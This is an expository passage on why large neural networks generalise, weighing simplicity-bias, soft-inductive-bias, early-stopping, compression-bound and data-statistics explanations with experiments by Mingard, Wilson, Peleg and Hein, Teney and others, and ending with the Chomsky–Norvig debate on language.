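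Geoffrey Hinton suggested a simpler explanation in an interview with Stephen Hanson, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022). He had trained a network with about half a billion parameters on MNIST's 60,000 training images, to match his estimate of the ratio of synapses to glances in a human life. He said it worked because it very quickly stopped making errors on the training data and so stopped learning, which he called "basically early stopping".

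Early stopping usually means ending training when accuracy on held-out data stops improving, often well before an exact fit. This accounts for some of the evidence. Nakkiran and colleagues report that double descent often disappears if training ends at the best moment, although they found an exception on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues saw test accuracy on ImageNet without regularisers reach 63.2 percent during training and then fall to 59.8, but they saw no benefit from stopping early on CIFAR-10, where networks trained to an exact fit generalised well. In some cases with mislabelled data, Nakkiran and colleagues found that training past the peak in test error led to a lower error than stopping at the first minimum.

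In Hinton's version, the network stops only after it has fitted the training data, so his version doesn't explain why the function it has found is a good one. A network trained on random labels also stops making training errors, but its function is useless. Later in the interview, Hinton said it would be nice to understand why large networks find real regularities, and guessed that fitting the data through regularities is easier than fitting it through coincidences.

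### Models that see their data once

The image networks in these experiments trained on the same examples many times, in some cases for 4,000 passes. Developers of large language models often have so much text that they use most of it only once. The model then predicts each passage before training on it, so its average error on the latest passages estimates its error on new text, provided there are few duplicates. Such a model doesn't fit its training text exactly and has almost no generalisation gap.

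Wilson notes that large language models are often not overparameterised. Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens (words or pieces of words), or 20 tokens per parameter. Storing its weights at 16 bits each takes less than one bit per training token, compared with more than 500 bits per training photograph for the CIFAR-10 version of Inception. If tokens were independent, which they aren't, the Occam bound would limit the gap between Chinchilla's training and test error rates to about 0.53. The same calculation gives 13.5 for the Inception network. Chinchilla's bound is still too high to be of much use, but modest compression would lower it.

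Belkin and colleagues estimated that an exact fit to ImageNet, a large image collection, might take a billion parameters, more than many networks trained on it had. They concluded that the classical curve was the better guide for networks too small to fit their data exactly. Their estimate was probably too high for classification, since a network with only about 25 million parameters fitted 95 percent of ImageNet's labels after they had been randomised.

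Double descent may therefore matter little for building large models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) discusses its practical irrelevance but credits it with a key role in making researchers re-examine the principles of deep learning. Interpolation can still occur when developers fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a small specialised dataset, often for several passes.

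For the main training run, the puzzle is why error on new text falls so far given the amount of text available. A model that only stored passages would also have a training error that accurately reflected its performance on new text, but that error would be high.

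## The view that deep networks favour simple functions

A network that can fit any labels needs an inductive bias to predict well, because many of the functions that fit its training data are useless on new cases. The physicist Ard Louis and his group at Oxford think much of this bias is present before training starts. They argue that far more of the possible weight settings produce simple functions than complicated ones. If so, picking at random among all the settings that fit the data would usually give a fairly simple function.

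### Many weight settings, one function

Training adjusts a network's weights, but its predictions depend only on the function the weights compute, and many settings of the weights compute the same function. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) call the rule that assigns a function to each setting the *parameter-function map*. P(f) is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function f.

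A single unit is small enough to work this out exactly. Suppose it has two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise. There are 16 possible functions of two such inputs. If w₁, w₂ and b are equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, the functions have these probabilities:

| Functions | Probability of each |
|---|---|
| always 0; always 1 | 13/48 |
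| x₁; x₂; and their opposites | 2/48 |
| x₁ or x₂; and its opposite | 2/48 |
| x₁ but not x₂; x₂ but not x₁; and their opposites | 2/48 |
| x₁ and x₂; and its opposite | 1/48 |
| exactly one of x₁ and x₂; and its opposite | 0 |

More than half of all weight settings produce one of the two constant functions, although nobody designed the unit to prefer them. A single unit cannot compute the last two functions, which need a hidden layer. "Or" is twice as likely as "and", though most people would call them equally simple, so the preference isn't purely for simplicity.

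### Seven yes-or-no inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 2^7 = 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 binary digits, one for each combination. There are 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38, and the network can compute almost all of them.

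The researchers drew up to 10 billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function came up. If all functions had been equally likely, the chance of seeing even one of them twice would have been negligible. In fact some came up again and again. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to

P(r) = 1/(r ln 2^128) ≈ 1/(89r).

By this formula, the most common function comes up about once in 89 draws. The formula has no adjustable constants. If it holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can only measure probabilities down to about one in ten billion, so most of that range is extrapolated.

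They measured simplicity with a score based on Lempel-Ziv compression, a method for shrinking computer files. The method reads a function's 128 outputs in a fixed order and cuts them into chunks, ending each chunk as soon as it stops being a copy of something earlier. The string 0101010101010101 has three chunks (0, 1 and the rest), while 0110100010111001 has seven. Every function that came up frequently had a low score. Changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference, and other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical expression for the function, gave a similar pattern.

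Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this from a general result about maps from inputs to outputs. Camargo and Louis had derived it with Kamal Dingle, and the three had checked it on examples as different as RNA folding and option pricing. If K(f) is the measured complexity of f, then

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on f. The reason is the correspondence between probabilities and codes. In the code that matches the random network, f has a codeword of about −log₂ P(f) bits. A program that contains a description of the network, followed by that codeword, can print f. A function with a high probability must therefore have a short program, apart from the part that describes the network. But that part could easily be longer than 128 bits, and any function here can be written out in 128 bits. For so small a system, the counts are better evidence than the theorem.

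The inequality also gives only an upper bound on probability, so some simple functions may be rare. It doesn't show that a map is biased, only what form any bias must take. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested a more realistic case, using a random four-layer image network to label 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The more probable labellings were again simpler, with complexity now measured roughly by how densely the boundaries between classes were packed around the photographs.

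### How strong the bias has to be

A preference for simple functions may still be too weak to matter, because there are far more complicated functions than simple ones. About 2^K functions have a complexity of K bits, so a learner that chose uniformly at random from the functions that fit its data would almost always choose a complicated one. If it saw 64 of the 128 input combinations, 2^64 functions would fit, and its predictions for the other 64 would be no better than guessing.

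Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, argue that the bias of ordinary networks is just strong enough to offset this growth. If each function of complexity K has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), then all the functions of that complexity together have a probability proportional to

2^K × 2^(−K) = 1,

which is the same for every K. The earlier formula for the r-th most common function agrees with this, since the functions ranked from 2^K to 2^(K+1) share about 1/128 of the total probability whatever K is. Mingard and colleagues drew 100 million random weight settings for a ten-layer network and found that its probability was indeed spread almost evenly over levels of complexity. The scaling resembles Solomonoff's prior, although the network uses a crude and computable stand-in for the shortest program.

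A slightly weaker bias would leave complex functions more probable, as a group, than simple ones. Suppose the probability of a function fell as 2^(−0.8K). A particular function of complexity 20 would still be 2^64 times as probable as a particular function of complexity 100. But there are 2^80 times as many functions of complexity 100, so as a group they would be 2^16, or about 65,000, times as probable.

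### Weakening the bias on purpose

Earlier evidence for this view was only a correlation, because researchers couldn't vary a network's bias towards simple functions and measure the effect. Mingard and colleagues found a way to vary it in networks whose units apply tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve. When the random starting weights of such a network have a large enough spread, the network enters a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. This makes complicated functions more common. Increasing the spread makes almost no difference to the bias in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums and the sum itself otherwise.

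They compared networks with spreads (standard deviations) of 1 and 8, training each from 1,000 random starts on 64 of the 128 input combinations until it made no training errors. On simple targets, the network with a spread of 8 generalised much worse. It usually found functions more complicated than the target, while the other network usually found simpler ones. On very complicated targets, both did badly. Yet even the network with a spread of 8 favoured simplicity by most standards, since its simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, noted that a bias weakened this much might still deserve to be called Occam's razor.

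Mingard and colleagues also predicted what trained networks would do, using only random weights and the target. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m training examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. So the probability that training ends at complexity K should be roughly proportional to

P(K) × (1 − ε(K))^m,

where P(K) is the probability that random weights give a function of complexity K, and ε(K) is the error of the most accurate functions at that complexity. These predictions matched the networks' behaviour well for three targets, several sizes of training set and both spreads.

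With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on a tenth of inputs has a chance of 0.9^64, or about 1 in 850, of fitting them all. If it is about ten bits simpler than the target, the bias makes it about 1,000 times as probable as the target before training. By the formula, the network is then about as likely to learn this function as to learn the target. With 100 examples, the wrong function would need to be about 15 bits simpler to be as likely as the target.

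The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained larger tanh networks on 1,000 MNIST digits and 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Raising the spread of the starting weights made random networks more complicated and trained ones less accurate. They could not make the full prediction for networks this large, so the evidence here is again mostly a resemblance.

The bias helps only with targets that suit it. By the no-free-lunch theorem, the networks with spreads of 1 and 8 and the learner with no bias all do no better than guessing when averaged over every possible target. Mingard and colleagues also separate the question of why large networks generalise from the question of why some generalise better than others, and claim to address only the first. The second covers many differences between networks, including the wide gap in test accuracy between Zhang and colleagues' plain network and their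 Inception network. Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from biases other than simplicity.

### Wilson's soft preference

Wilson thinks that none of this requires a new theory of generalisation. In his view, the mistake was to assume that a learner must have a small model class. He recommends a very flexible class with a *soft inductive bias*, which favours some functions over others without ruling any out.

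His main example is the high-degree polynomial with larger penalties for higher powers of x. The learner minimises

misfit to the data + Σ γ^j w_j²,

where w_j is the coefficient of x^j and γ is greater than 1. Take the model y = w₁x + w₂x², with γ = 10, and suppose the data must be fitted exactly. After one observation, y = 1 at x = 1, the learner picks w₁ = 0.91 and w₂ = 0.09, which is nearly a straight line. At x = 3 it predicts 3.5, whereas equal penalties would have given 6. If a second observation then shows y = 4 at x = 2, the only exact fit is y = x², and the learner switches to it despite the penalty. Wilson compared polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15 with a degree-15 polynomial that had a growing penalty. On three problems of different complexity, the last was at least as accurate as the other two for every amount of data.

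A soft bias can also replace a rule that designers would normally build into a network. A molecule has the same properties however it is turned, so a designer might force a network to give the same answer for every rotation. Wilson reports that a network with only a preference for this symmetry did as well as one with the symmetry built in, and did much better when the symmetry was only approximate.

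The mathematics for this is old. In the Occam bound, each rule's allowance depends on the length of its codeword, but any set of prior probabilities P(h) fixed before seeing the data works just as well, with ln(1/P(h)) in place of |h| ln 2. The bound for a probable function is then low even if the class contains every possible function. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a related bound for a learner that draws random weights until they fit the training set. If P(S) is the probability that one random draw fits all m examples, the learner's expected error is at most about

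1 − P(S)^(1/m),

leaving out a small term. Random weights fit coin-toss labels with an average probability of 2^(−m), which gives a ceiling of 50 percent, as it should. If they fit the real labels with a probability of 2^(−m/10), the ceiling is 7 percent. Unlike the VC dimension, this quantity distinguishes real labels from random ones.

Wilson concludes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He is right that the old bounds can accommodate a network that fits random labels. But they guarantee good predictions only if training finds a function that fits well and was probable beforehand, and they don't explain why training finds one. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to favour compressible functions more strongly. He suspects that, as networks grow, the settings that generalise well fill a growing share of the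 space of weights, so that almost any method of training will find them.

### Architecture or gradient descent

If Wilson is right, gradient descent should be needed only to find an exact fit in reasonable time, not to make the network generalise. Chiang, Ni and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), tested this idea with a method they call guess and check. It draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, keeps the network if it classifies all the training examples correctly, and otherwise draws again.

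According to the slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, the network had more than 10,000 weights and learned to tell two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images apart from between 2 and 32 examples. Larger training sets were impractical, because coin tosses would match all 32 labels only once in about 4 billion attempts. Some settings of the weights fitted the training images but got all 10,000 test images wrong, though guess and check rarely found any that bad. The accuracy of guess and check was close to gradient descent's when the researchers compared networks that fitted the training data by similar margins, after rescaling the weights to a standard size. When they didn't match the margins, gradient descent was much more accurate.

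Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the comparison had handicapped gradient descent. Starting weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large, so the network's outputs are large too. Once every training example is on the right side, the measured loss is already tiny and training nearly stops. Peleg and Hein repeated the test with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, training 2,000 networks by each method:

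| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent, weights starting between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

The size of the weights made no difference to guess and check, because rescaling a layer of this network doesn't change its classifications. On this small task, a randomly chosen network that fit the training data achieved about 70 percent of gradient descent's improvement over chance. Both the architecture and the training method matter, and the architecture contributes more than many people had assumed.

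Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks. Wider networks generalised better under gradient descent, but guess and check gained almost nothing from width, so they attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent. Extra layers made guess and check generalise worse, and gradient descent either got worse too or stayed the same, which suggests that the architecture is responsible. They don't claim that depth is harmful with more data. Chiang and colleagues had reported that guess and check improves with width, but their result depended on how they rescaled the weights before comparing networks. When Peleg and Hein rescaled by how sharply a network's output changes with its input, the trend reversed.

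These results also make Mingard and colleagues' intervention harder to interpret. Larger starting weights made gradient descent worse in Peleg and Hein's networks, even though they left the bias of random networks unchanged. The same effect on gradient descent could explain part of the damage in Mingard and colleagues' image networks. It is less likely to explain the damage in their networks with seven inputs, where the probabilities from random weights predicted the results of training.

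Theory hasn't settled the matter either. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, in which a learner fills in the missing entries of a table by writing it as a product of matrices. It proves that guess and check gets worse as the matrices get wider and better as more of them are multiplied together, roughly the opposite of what Peleg and Hein saw. The mathematics of random matrices suggests that this is because the entries of a product of very wide random matrices behave almost like independent random numbers, so the known entries carry almost no information about the missing ones. A product of many random matrices tends to be much simpler, with each entry roughly equal to a number for its row times a number for its column.

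For ReLU networks there is a more favourable result. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network with D layers of W units and draw its weights at random from all the settings that fit n training examples. They assume that some smaller network, with d layers of w units, computes the target almost exactly. They prove that the large network's error is then, with high probability, at most about

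w d W D / n,

apart from logarithmic factors. The proof counts the ways to hide the small network inside the large one. In each layer, the weights leading into the w units of the small network have to be close to particular values, but the weights into the other units can be almost anything, as long as the small network's units nearly ignore them. With W = 1,000, D = 10 and w = 10, that fixes about 100,000 weights out of 10 million. So many settings contain the small network that they swamp the settings that fit the data by accident.

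The theorem shows that a good fit needn't depend on a clever training method. But the bound rises with W, so it doesn't explain why wider networks often do better. Noise also weakens the bound. If a fraction ε of the labels are wrong, it is of order Wε, so with 1,000 units per layer, one wrong label in a thousand makes it useless. Most importantly for the dispute about Occam's razor, the theorem assumes that a network much smaller than the one in use can compute the target. This makes the target simple only relative to the network in use, since the smaller network might itself have millions of weights.

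### Which features come first

A simplicity bias can also lead a network to the wrong feature, as with the colour of the boxes. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use minimum description length to predict when this will happen. They treat a trained network as if it had chosen the rule p with the lowest total cost for N examples:

cost = L(p) + N × (average bits per label, given p),

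where L(p) is the length of the rule. As usual with minimum description length, longer rules become worthwhile as N grows.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.8 bits of uncertainty per label, a second takes 2,000 bits and leaves 0.3, and a third takes 10,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The first rule gives the shortest total description of rule and labels up to 3,800 examples, the second from there to 40,000, and the third beyond that.

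Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The networks could use a digit's shape or its colour, which tended to match the right answer in the training data. In other tests, the images also had small watermarks that helped predict the answer, but only if a network had learned many arbitrary patterns. The networks relied on colour when they had little data and switched to shape when they had more. When watermarks were available, the networks switched from shape to watermarks with still more data. The first switch took less data when colour was less reliable, and the second took more data when there were more watermark patterns. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the real networks switched gradually rather than suddenly, as the theory predicts they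 should.

More data therefore helped at first, because the colour shortcut became too inaccurate for its simplicity to make up for. Adding still more data did harm, because a network that relies on watermarks will fail on digits from a new source with different watermarks. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the data can sometimes keep a network relying on the more dependable feature. Their theory assumes that each rule uses a single kind of feature, whereas real tasks usually offer many that overlap.

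Their measure of length also depends on the network. To find L(p) for shape, they trained the same kind of network on data where only shape was informative, and added up its extra loss on new examples until it had learned the feature. A simple feature, in this sense, is one that the network learns from few examples. It is therefore unsurprising that networks learn simple features first, but the measure does predict how much data a network needs before it switches from one feature to another.

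## Why a preference for simple functions should suit the data

Mingard and colleagues argue that trained networks favour simple functions, but that preference helps only where simple functions predict well. In August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues objected that the usual explanations of deep learning skip this point. Those explanations start from a real bias among the functions that fit the data, such as a preference for small weights. Their proponents call it a simplicity bias and take for granted that simplicity is good for prediction.

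A theorem in classical theory shows that if a model class has low capacity, training error is close to true error for any source of data. The newer accounts instead assume that a preference for simple functions suits the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual functions. They think the word "simplicity" has taken the place of the theorem, and makes a substantial claim about the data look like a familiar rule of method. They remark that one could just as well call the new principle a preference for complexity, since it relies on an enormous model class.

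The classical explanation is incomplete too, because an informative training error is little use if the class contains no accurate function. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept this, but they argue that classical theory at least explains the small generalisation gap without assuming that the domain is simple, whereas the newer accounts explain nothing without an assumption of that kind.

### Compression bounds as a possible counterexample

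The Occam bound is a candidate for the missing theorem, because it limits each rule's generalisation gap according to the rule's length. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues compressed trained networks and applied a bound of this type to them. The resulting limits were low enough to be informative, even for networks with far more parameters than examples. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this works only if the networks that fit the data also have short descriptions in the chosen code. Lotfi and colleagues attribute that to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets, but this is the kind of assumption in dispute.

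Wilson, a co-author of the 2022 paper, could reply that nobody has to assume beforehand that the data have structure, because a highly compressible network that fits them is evidence of it. Suppose a network compresses to 5,000 bits and gets 5 percent of 50,000 training labels wrong. With 95 percent confidence, its true error is at most 24 percent, whatever process produced the labels. Structural risk minimisation has no advantage here, because it too gives a low bound only if some small class happens to contain a good fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues come close to conceding this when they describe Wilson's bound as essentially structural risk minimisation with weights based on Kolmogorov complexity.

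This answer seems right about the guarantee, but it doesn't explain why a network with a short description should fit photographs or sentences. The bound would hold equally well for a code that gave bizarre functions short descriptions. The answer also doesn't help with networks that fit noise exactly, since any description of such a network has to include the noise.

### The argument from physics

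Simple functions may work because the world is simple. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2017) gives a specific version of this idea. There are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale pictures with a million pixels and 256 shades, and an arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would have to list an answer for each one. Yet networks with only a few million weights can tell them apart. The paper's explanation is that physical processes generate only a tiny fraction of the conceivable datasets, and that small networks happen to work well on much the same fraction.

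Physicists call −ln p(x), the negative logarithm of the probability of some data x, the Hamiltonian. In physics it is usually a polynomial of degree 2 to 4. Suppose the data are a thousand successive readings of air pressure from a microphone, and the polynomial is quadratic. Leaving out the constant, it has 501,500 coefficients, one for each reading, each squared reading and each pair of readings. Physical influences are local, and if each reading interacts only with its neighbours in time, 2,999 coefficients remain. If the same law also holds at every moment, a form of symmetry, only 3 distinct coefficients remain.

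Networks can compute such polynomials with few units. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick prove that four hidden units can multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy, so the number of units needed grows with the number of multiplications rather than the number of possible inputs.

They argue that depth helps because things in nature form in stages. In their simplified example, the choice of cat or dog determines an animal's colouring and posture, these determine a flat image, and a background is added last. A deep network can undo these stages one after another. Doing everything in a single layer can require far more units. Multiplying 20 numbers takes at least 2^20 units, about a million, in one hidden layer, but only about 80 in a deep network.

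This answer most directly contradicts Vapnik, who thought it wrong to assume that a few simple rules govern the world. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick point out that the standard model of particle physics, with 32 parameters, fixes the whole probability distribution of pictures of a galaxy. But as with natural selection and the beetle's markings, a short law doesn't guarantee a short predictor. It may not even allow a practical one, as with the pseudorandom boxes. They mention cryptography themselves, and they grant that simple physics can produce complicated data when some variables are unobserved.

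The paper also deals only with whether a network of reasonable size can represent a function, not with whether training will find it. It makes it plausible that fairly small networks can do many useful tasks, as Madhow and Wang's theorem assumes. The success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but Sterkenburg and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on that evidence can't then use the world's simplicity to explain the success.

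### One bias for many datasets

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tried to measure simplicity in the data directly. The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible datasets, almost none of which can be compressed, but real datasets can be. An ordinary compression program reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but the result was 837 megabytes when the researchers shuffled the data first. For a collection of recorded speech, the figures were 8.4 and 9.7 gigabytes.

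For prediction, what matters is whether the labels are compressible once the inputs are known. A trained model provides a two-part code for them, so with n examples

bits per label ≤ average loss in bits + (length of the model in bits)/n,

apart from small terms. Goldblum and colleagues trained plain networks on tables of data from several fields and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. (A convolutional network scans a picture with small filters, so its design assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together.) In most cases the compressed model and the remaining loss together took far fewer bits than the labels written out in full.

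This shows little more than that real labels are not coin tosses, because by the same inequality, any model that does better than chance will compress the labels once n is large enough. Saying that real labels are compressible is therefore close to saying that they are predictable, which everybody already knew.

An experiment by Goldblum and colleagues gives better evidence for a shared bias. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks, and turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels therefore had no particular relation to each other. Convolutional networks still predicted well, and bounds calculated from their compressed size came close to their test error. So some of the bias that helps these networks with photographs also helps with very different data.

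Language models had a similar preference. The researchers generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15, .... The probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and the largest version of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more than the small versions did. GPT-2, an earlier model, favoured repetitive sequences even with random weights, before any training. These tests measure the models' preference but don't show that it suits the data.

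Goldblum and colleagues' description of real data as having low complexity needn't contradict Vapnik's view, because a dataset can be highly compressible relative to its size and still require an enormous model. The compressed reviews still take up 3 billion bits. This is only an upper limit on their complexity, but nothing in the experiment suggests that a rule with a few parameters could describe them.

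### Order that people put into data

Some of the order in the data may come from the people who collect it, since they choose the categories, gather examples that fit them and put everything into a standard format. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise this possibility without endorsing it. Collecting data this way could leave simple patterns for a network to find without anyone inserting them by hand, even though an image network receives only raw colour values.

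Standard photograph collections probably suit a preference for simple functions. They contain few animals that could pass for either a cat or a dog, so most examples lie far from the boundary between classes, which makes learning easier. Sterkenburg and colleagues think this explanation works less well for internet text, because developers take more or less whatever people have written.

This answer is compatible with Vapnik's view, since the datasets could be orderly even if the world is as complicated as he thought. But it gives less reason to trust the networks. If a simple function works because of how people chose the examples, it may fail on unselected cases, as Marty and colleagues' networks would if the digits had different watermarks.

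### The statistics of photographs

Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, deny that any fixed ordering of hypotheses from simple to complex can predict which ones will generalise in every domain. They think a preference for certain functions works when it matches facts about the data, and they try to identify those facts for photographs.

They start with pictures that Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek took in the woods of a New Jersey state park in the 1990s. Ruderman and Bialek measured how strongly brightness varies at each spatial frequency k, where low frequencies correspond to large shapes and high ones to fine detail. The strength followed a power law:

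S(k) = A / k^(2 − η), with η = 0.19.

Each doubling of the frequency cuts the strength by a factor of 3.5, for coarse and fine patterns alike, so the statistics stay the same when the camera zooms in or out. They also changed little when Ruderman turned every pixel either black or white, with η rising only to 0.20.

Ruderman reproduced the power law with a model in which cardboard shapes, each a single shade of grey, are dropped on the ground at random. Brightness jumps only at the edges of the shapes, and the law appears if their apparent sizes follow a suitable distribution. Other researchers have since found similar laws in the standard image datasets.

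Batterman and Woodward connect this with the preference for small weights. Functions with small weights tend to change gradually, and so does the brightness of a photograph, except at the edges of objects. Tabular data lacks this smoothness, and Batterman and Woodward report that methods based on decision trees outperform networks on it.

Correlations between pairs of pixels can show which pixels belong to the same object, but Batterman and Woodward think telling a dog from a cat requires correlations among three or more pixels. In a small test on MNIST, they found that three-pixel correlations separated the digits much better than pairwise correlations did. They also cite experiments by Maria Refinetti and colleagues, in which networks seemed to learn the average of each class first, then pairwise correlations, and only later higher-order ones.

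The statistics of photographs can't explain generalisation unless the labels also depend on the pictures in a suitable way. When Zhang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 photographs random labels, the pictures kept their power laws, but there was no relation between picture and label left to learn. Batterman and Woodward reply that a network presumably needs much larger weights to fit random labels than real ones. That is plausible, but then the important fact is the smoothness of the relation between picture and label, and their evidence is mostly about the smoothness of the pictures.

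This answer is the closest to Vapnik's position. Batterman and Woodward doubt that networks compute the simple polynomials in the argument from physics. They think the functions networks do compute could be too "complex and gerrymandered" to match any human concept, even if photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow.

### Changing the bias

If one preference for simplicity suits nearly all real data, then changing that preference should worsen results on nearly all of it. Damien Teney and his co-authors tested this by changing the *activation function*, the curve (such as ReLU or tanh) that each unit applies to its weighted sum.

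Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, first looked at networks with random weights. ReLU networks almost always computed slowly varying functions. As in Mingard and colleagues' experiments, large weights changed this for tanh networks but not for ReLU networks. Extra depth had the same effect, and networks with sine or bell-shaped activation functions behaved like tanh networks. Some other common components also favoured slow variation, including residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. So the usual bias comes from particular design choices, not from networks in general. The researchers also built a network with no preference between slow and fast variation. Gradient descent could train it, but it was useless in practice.

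In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learned the activation function from data. They represented the function by its values at about 50 points. They repeatedly trained a small network from fresh weights, measured its error on held-out examples and adjusted the values to reduce that error. For image classification, this hardly improved on ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a slightly smoother curve, much like one that designers already use.

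The result changed when the same networks had to give the class as a number. For MNIST, the network output a single value, and the researchers rounded it to the nearest digit. These are the accuracies on new images, with the curve learned separately for each dataset:

| Images | ReLU | Learned curve |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 73.9% | 75.1% |
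| House numbers (SVHN) | 42.9% | 54.1% |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 16.1% | 22.6% |

The more accurate networks computed less smooth functions. The pictures and categories were the same as before, so the bias no longer suited the data only because people had recorded the answers differently. This is good evidence that data collection matters, just as changing from centimetres to millimetres altered which weights were smallest. The learned curves didn't always transfer to other data. The one for CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 76.7 to 57.6 percent.

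Teney and colleagues also tested networks on 16 tables of real data. ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted decision trees, and networks with learned curves closed the gap. Those with a separate learned curve for each column did best, and sometimes beat the trees. In a table, a small change in one column, such as from Friday to Saturday, can change the right answer abruptly. A tree can represent this jump with a single split, whereas a ReLU network tends to smooth it out. On some of the tables, though, the simplest functions were the most accurate and ReLU did well.

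These results are consistent with the airline-delay experiment, because a bias can beat chance and still be worse than another bias. Despite these results, networks can do well on some tables. Goldblum and colleagues cite a transformer, trained to imitate Bayesian inference, that had achieved the best results on small tables by 2022.

The largest gains came on 22 algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 27. ReLU networks averaged 19.9 percent accuracy on new cases, while networks with a single curve learned for all the tasks averaged 61.5 percent. Learned curves also made training about ten times faster on addition with remainders.

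Teney and colleagues count these tasks as cases where a preference for simplicity hurts, which is true only if "simple" means slowly varying. Changing either number changes the remainder, so the function varies as fast as possible, but its rule takes one line to write. A learner that preferred short programs would have found it easily. These tasks are evidence against equating the networks' bias with Occam's razor, but they don't support Vapnik, because the domain has a simple rule. The tabular datasets on which less smooth functions did better are stronger support for him, although a short rule with sharp thresholds might be enough there too.

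The experiments used small, plain networks, and Teney and colleagues accept that the usual bias toward simple functions works very well on average. But extra tuning doesn't explain the gains. On the clothing images, learned activation functions averaged 56.6 percent across all the settings searched, against 53.1 for ReLU, and choosing the best setting added only 0.6 points.

Goldblum and colleagues could still defend a single method for all domains by making the choice of bias part of the method. They calculate that someone could compare 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples, keep the best, and have 99 percent confidence that its true error is within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error. Teney and colleagues' search for a curve works this way. Such a procedure can work in both simple and complex domains, but only if one of the candidates suits the data. A preference for smooth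 functions is then one candidate among many.

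## Prediction without a simple theory: language, proteins and weather

People who say that deep networks can succeed without a simple theory often cite language, protein structure or the weather, as Dubova and colleagues did with proteins. These lack a simple theory in different senses. No short account of grammar predicts what people write nearly as well as a language model does. Biochemists understand the forces that fold a protein, but can't carry out the calculation for most proteins. Meteorologists have forecast the weather for decades with a compact set of equations for the atmosphere, but networks now often forecast it more accurately.

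### Language and the demand for explanation

The best-known simple theory of language is Noam Chomsky's. In the version he published in 1981, people are born with the basic structure of language, and languages differ in the settings of a few switches. One switch determines whether speakers can drop a pronoun. It is on for Spanish, where "tengo hambre" (literally "have hunger") means "I'm hungry", and off for English.

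At a symposium in 2011, Chomsky complained that builders of statistical models counted approximating "unanalyzed data" as success, a standard he thought new in the history of science. He had elsewhere compared gathering observations to collecting butterflies, and contrasted it with research, which looks for explanatory principles. Peter Norvig, one of the Google researchers who had recommended data over elegant theories of language, replied in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011). He placed Chomsky on the opposite side from Breiman's algorithmic modellers, arguing that Chomsky kept the model simple and gave up on fitting the data. For example, a single yes-or-no switch for whether a language drops pronouns doesn't describe English, whose speakers sometimes drop them (as in "Wish you were here").

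Norvig's spelling example shows that a short rule can be inaccurate. In a trillion words of English text, the letters IE were almost four times as common as EI, so the rule "I before E" gives the right order 79 percent of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75 percent, because words such as "science" and "society" make CIE almost three times as common as CEI. Norvig suggests that a table of probabilities for the 456,976 four-letter sequences could be ten times as accurate, but he grants that it would give no concise insight into how spelling works. A model that gave such insight would have to account for syllables and the languages that words came from.

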